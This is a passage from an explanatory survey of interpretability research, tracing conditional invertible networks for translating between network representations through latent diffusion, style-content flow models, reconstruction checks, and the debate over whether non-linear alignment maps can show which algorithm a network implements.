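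By this standard, setting the beard factor should put a beard on a woman's face, but the Heidelberg model leaves her face unchanged. This may be because the model avoids producing faces that are rare in its training data. The first paper's beard edits also avoided such faces, but by changing the person's gender. This explanation is simpler than defending the claim by treating the factor as a tendency to grow a beard that takes effect only in men. The training pairs share a visible label, and they contain no information about such a tendency or about which attribute causes the other.

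The better FID scores do not help decide between these explanations. A method that ignores a request for a bearded woman will produce a more typical face, and probably a better score, than one that carries it out.

### Linking two networks

In May 2020, three months before ECCV, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) released *Network Fusion for Content Creation with Conditional INNs*, a CVPR workshop paper that used the conditional INN for another purpose, translating between two existing networks without retraining either. A longer version appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

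In the main example, BERT, a language model, turns a caption into a representation z. BigGAN can generate a picture from a code c, but it cannot take captions as input. The conditional INN connects them by turning z and a random v into a code for BigGAN. A caption leaves much of a picture unspecified, and v supplies the missing details, so different values of v give different pictures for the same caption.

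The combination achieved an FID of 30.63, against 32.64 for DM-GAN, a network built specifically to generate pictures from text. The group trained the conditional INN on a single GPU, which shows how little computing power it can take to connect existing models. The whole system required much more, because BERT and BigGAN had already been trained with far greater computing power.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), one of the four reviewers pointed out that FID does not check whether the translation is accurate. The reviewer asked for tests of how well each picture matches its caption and whether edited faces have the intended attributes. After reading the group's reply, the reviewer called the paper significant but still considered the missing tests a weakness.

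In the NeurIPS paper, the group also used the method to diagnose a segmentation network, which assigns a label, such as sky or grass, to every pixel of a picture. They translated its layers one by one into the code of an image generator and generated several pictures from each. As with FaceNet, features that vary between pictures from the same layer are candidates for what that layer has discarded. Feeding the pictures back into the segmentation network would show whether its representation stays the same.

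## 2021 to 2026: later methods and the challenge to non-linear translation

In the second 2020 paper, a conditional INN, guided by another network's hidden representation, generates codes for a separately trained autoencoder. Latent diffusion, the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, has a similar structure. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, including Esser and Ommer, introduced it in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021).

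A diffusion model is trained to predict the random noise that has been mixed into its training data. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Doing this on pixels takes a lot of computation, and training the strongest models often took hundreds of GPU days. The group therefore trained an autoencoder once and ran the diffusion model on its codes. For filling in missing parts of pictures, this was at least 2.7 times as fast as working on pixels, and FID improved by a factor of at least 1.6. Another network turns a caption or other input into a representation that guides the noise removal.

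The 2020 work studied the guiding network, so it kept that network's weights fixed. In latent diffusion, the guiding network can be trained together with the diffusion model. This suits image generation, but the pictures then show little about any network that existed beforehand. An INN also assigns each picture a definite v, while a diffusion model needs an extra inversion procedure to find the noise for a given picture.

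Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion paper does not support describing Stable Diffusion as a product of the interpretability research. It describes two-stage training as common practice and takes its autoencoder from the group's December 2020 work on image generation with transformers. It mentions network-to-network translation only briefly, as one of several earlier two-stage methods, and cites neither interpretability paper. The clearest documented link is financial, since the acknowledgements list KI Absicherung, the automated driving project that also supported the 2020 interpretability work.

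### Separating style from content by learning to merge them

Ommer's group, by then in Munich, returned to separating concepts with an invertible model in *SCFlow* (Ma, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to split an image into style and content, such as cubism and a dog. Nobody has pictures of pure style or pure content to train on, so they trained a model to merge the two and then ran it backwards.

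They used an image generator to redraw 10,000 photographs in 51 styles each, which gave 510,000 images. CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a shared space, converted each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. One training input might be the embedding of a dog in a random style, followed by the embedding of a random scene in cubist style. The target is the embedding of the same dog in cubist style, repeated to match the input's length.

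The model learns by flow matching. It places the input x₀ at time 0 and the target x₁ at time 1, and picks a random point on the straight line between them:

x_t = (1 - t) · x₀ + t · x₁

A network predicts the velocity, x₁ - x₀, from x_t and t. Following the predicted velocities from time 0 to time 1 merges style and content, and following them backwards separates the two. Unlike the outputs of T, the values at time 0 and time 1 don't have to follow a bell curve.

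Ma and colleagues attribute the separation to invertibility, but by default they take only one step in each direction. The backward step subtracts the velocity predicted at x₁. Because the loss is a squared error, the best prediction is an average, so the step leads to the average of all inputs that could have produced the cubist dog, which is the dog averaged over styles and cubism averaged over contents. The paper does find that the unwanted style and content come out close to the dataset's average. A network trained directly to predict x₀ from x₁ would learn the same averages, so the separation does not depend on invertibility in this setting. Unlike T and its inverse, one step forwards and one step back also don't cancel exactly.

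The group automatically clustered the separated embeddings and compared the clusters with the true labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement for 51 styles was 0.87, against 0.40 for the original CLIP embeddings. For 200 contents, it was 0.84 against 0.54. On ImageNet, nearest-neighbour search using the content embeddings identified the object in 66.3% of pictures, against 67.1% for CLIP, so removing the style reduced accuracy only slightly.

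A July 2026 successor from the same group was less favourable to SCFlow. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, found that its content and style embeddings leaked into each other. They measured how often an embedding's closest text description was the right one:

| Embedding | Content | Style | Styles absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
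| CLIP | 75.2% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
| SCFlow | 48.9% | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Successor | 76.9% | 89.1% | 72.2% |

SCFlow did worse than the CLIP embeddings it started from. Its successor keeps the flow and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together embeddings that share a content or style label and pushes the others apart. It applies this loss to the two endpoints implied by each predicted velocity. The FID of the merged results, computed with CLIP's features, fell from 25.90 to 15.77.

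Li and colleagues conclude that a generative objective alone does not separate the factors well enough. Träuble, Locatello and others had reached a related conclusion about models that learn without labels. Neither Munich paper tests how an existing classifier uses style or content, and the SCFlow paper does not cite the 2020 interpretability papers.

### Do the pictures map back?

Other researchers have also tried to show what a layer retains, as the second 2020 paper did, but with diffusion models instead of INNs. In 2021, Florian Bordes and colleagues did this for networks trained without labels.

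In *FeatInv* (2025), Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff cite both 2020 papers and add a check that the second one lacked. They run each generated picture back through the classifier and compare its representation with the original one. Their generator is a low-resolution version of Stable Diffusion, unchanged except for a trainable attachment that feeds in the classifier's representation. They take this representation from the last layer that still has a spatial layout, which in ResNet-50 is a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position.

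The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers also counted how often the classifier's first choice for the original was among its top five for the reconstruction. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which the same diffusion model received only the name of a class, and a result counted as correct if the classifier put that class in its top five.

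| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Top-5 match | Top-5, class name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 87% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% | 92% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% | 93% |

Neukirch and colleagues regard the alignment as very good, particularly for the two newer networks. The top-5 figures only weakly support this, because a generator given only the class does about as well. Cosine similarity is a stricter measure, and ResNet-50's value of 0.40 means much of its representation is unmatched. Differences between samples may therefore reflect the generator's errors as well as the classifier's invariances.

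Averaging the grid into a single list before generating made the results much worse, with similarities of 0.09 to 0.18 and top-5 matches of 42% to 47%. Averaging removes the layout, so some of this drop is unavoidable. The method also requires a separate generator for each combination of network and layer, and each generator took 45 to 60 hours to train on two GPUs.

### Swapping with a rotation

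A more fundamental challenge to translators such as T came from research that tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. In 2023 Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which resembles a factor swap but uses a linear map.

One of their tasks presents two pairs of objects. The network must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For A A B C, the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. For D E F F, the first pair does not match. If that result replaces the first pair's result in the calculation for A A B C, both results are now "no match", so the algorithm's answer changes to yes.

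Distributed alignment search makes the corresponding change in the network. It rotates the hidden representations of both inputs, copies a block of numbers from one to the other, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. The swap succeeds if the network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. The success rate is called interchange intervention accuracy. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make as many swaps as possible succeed.

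On this task, Geiger's group found no good match between the algorithm's steps and groups of individual neurons, but a rotation was enough to find a match (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). This agrees with the earlier evidence that concepts are spread over many neurons.

### Any network, any algorithm

The general theory behind the method, called causal abstraction, does not require a rotation. Any invertible map will do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms. Any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, provided that:

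- The possible inputs are countable, as digital images and texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always have different hidden representations.
- From every layer, some hidden representation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

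The proof constructs the map using the fact that countably many inputs produce only countably many hidden representations, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore send any two different representations to outputs that differ in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and so the value of every variable in the algorithm.

Swapping one of these numbers creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, so the map can translate it back into any unused hidden representation. The proof uses one that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm. In the example with A A B C and D E F F, any unused representation that leads to yes would work. The map works like a lookup table, and the network need not compare the pairs as the algorithm does. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

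A proof that such a map exists does not show that training can find one, so they also ran experiments. Their non-linear map was a reversible residual network, made of coupling layers like T's but with shifts and no scales. On the matching task, it achieved over 80% accuracy with a small, untrained network that had random weights. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%.

The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models were given sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. The non-linear map achieved near-perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, and rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once it was fully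 trained.

These untrained networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. Most likely, the map learned to solve the task itself. But what it learned was narrow, since accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data. The map also failed to align the matching network with an algorithm that simply stores the first object, and accuracy stayed at about 50%. The researchers suspect that the map was too small to do this.

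### What this means for the 2020 translators

Sutter and colleagues do not cite the 2020 papers or test image networks, but their result is relevant to any flexible invertible translator. Their map trains on the network's answers after each swap, so it can find whatever changes produce the desired answers. T, by contrast, trains only on pairs of images that share a concept, without using the classifier's output. Drift in the digit factor changed the ColorMNIST classifier's predictions even though the pair loss had not rewarded T for this, so the classifier's response is a separate check that the theorem does not undermine.

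The theorem does make it harder to conclude from a clean factor that the network had organised its information that way. Even a layer with random weights can contain nearly all the information in a picture, in scrambled form. T's coupling layers are at least as flexible as those in the reversible network, so T might unscramble the digit by itself. A convincing factor swap would then show only that the layer contained the information.

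The obvious control, which the first 2020 paper does not report, is to train T on a classifier with random weights and repeat the drift test. The useful comparison is between factors, because even an untrained classifier changes its predictions when its hidden values move far enough. If the digit factor matters much more than the colour factor in the trained classifier but not in the untrained one, the difference comes from training.

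The second paper comes closer to such a control because it followed SqueezeNet through training. As training went on, its measure attributed more of the variation to the digit and less to the background colour. If a conditional INN could find every concept equally well in every network, both shares should have stayed roughly level.

The theorem assumes that layers lose no information, which raises a different problem for that paper, because it studies the information a layer has discarded. Sutter and colleagues defend the assumption by proving that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost certainly satisfy it before training. They also found no two inputs with the same representation in their small networks. If the assumption also held for image classifiers, each z would belong to exactly one picture, and strictly speaking there would be no invariances to find.

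Suppose a layer stores a digit's shape as 1.1 and its colour only in the seventh decimal place, as in 1.1000008. A perfect conditional INN would recover the colour from that decimal place, and the layer would appear to have discarded nothing. One trained on a limited number of pictures would treat that decimal place as noise, and the colour would appear to be gone. "Discarded" in the second paper therefore has to mean that a network of t's size, with the available data, cannot recover the information. This meaning may be more useful in practice, since the classifier's remaining layers would also have trouble using such a faint signal, but it makes the invariances depend partly on t.

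### Replies, and the position of linear methods

Geiger and colleagues accept that the choice of maps has to be restricted. In their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted translations, and what people want from an explanation should inform the choice of that class. They connect the problem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, almost any object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging explanations by whether they generalise and predict. The map that Sutter and colleagues trained for Pythia failed one such test, the one with unfamiliar names. A comparable test for T would leave some animal species out of the training pairs and check whether the species factor still worked for them.

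Restricting the map to rotations blocks the construction in the proof, but it helps only if networks store concepts linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a variable affecting its output non-linearly, although researchers had found such cases in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for non-linear storage strong. The two groups disagree partly about definitions. Both cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as non-linear, while Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but multi-dimensional. A circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane, so distributed alignment search could still swap one day for another.

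Two papers from late 2026 show that the problem of interpretation remains open. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes knowing that a network agrees with an algorithm under interventions from knowing where the network represents each variable. Even exact agreement does not establish where the variables are represented. The same distinction applies to T's factors.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one test, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

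Sparse autoencoders, another interpretability tool, also rely on linear structure. They approximate a hidden representation as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each direction means. They need no labelled pairs, but unlike T they usually lose some of the representation. The findings in *Parasite Features* show that linearity alone is not evidence that a feature is real, but they concern alignment maps and do not show that a sparse autoencoder's directions are spurious. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps on difficult tasks when simple ones fail, because a network may store the concept in a form that no linear map can find.
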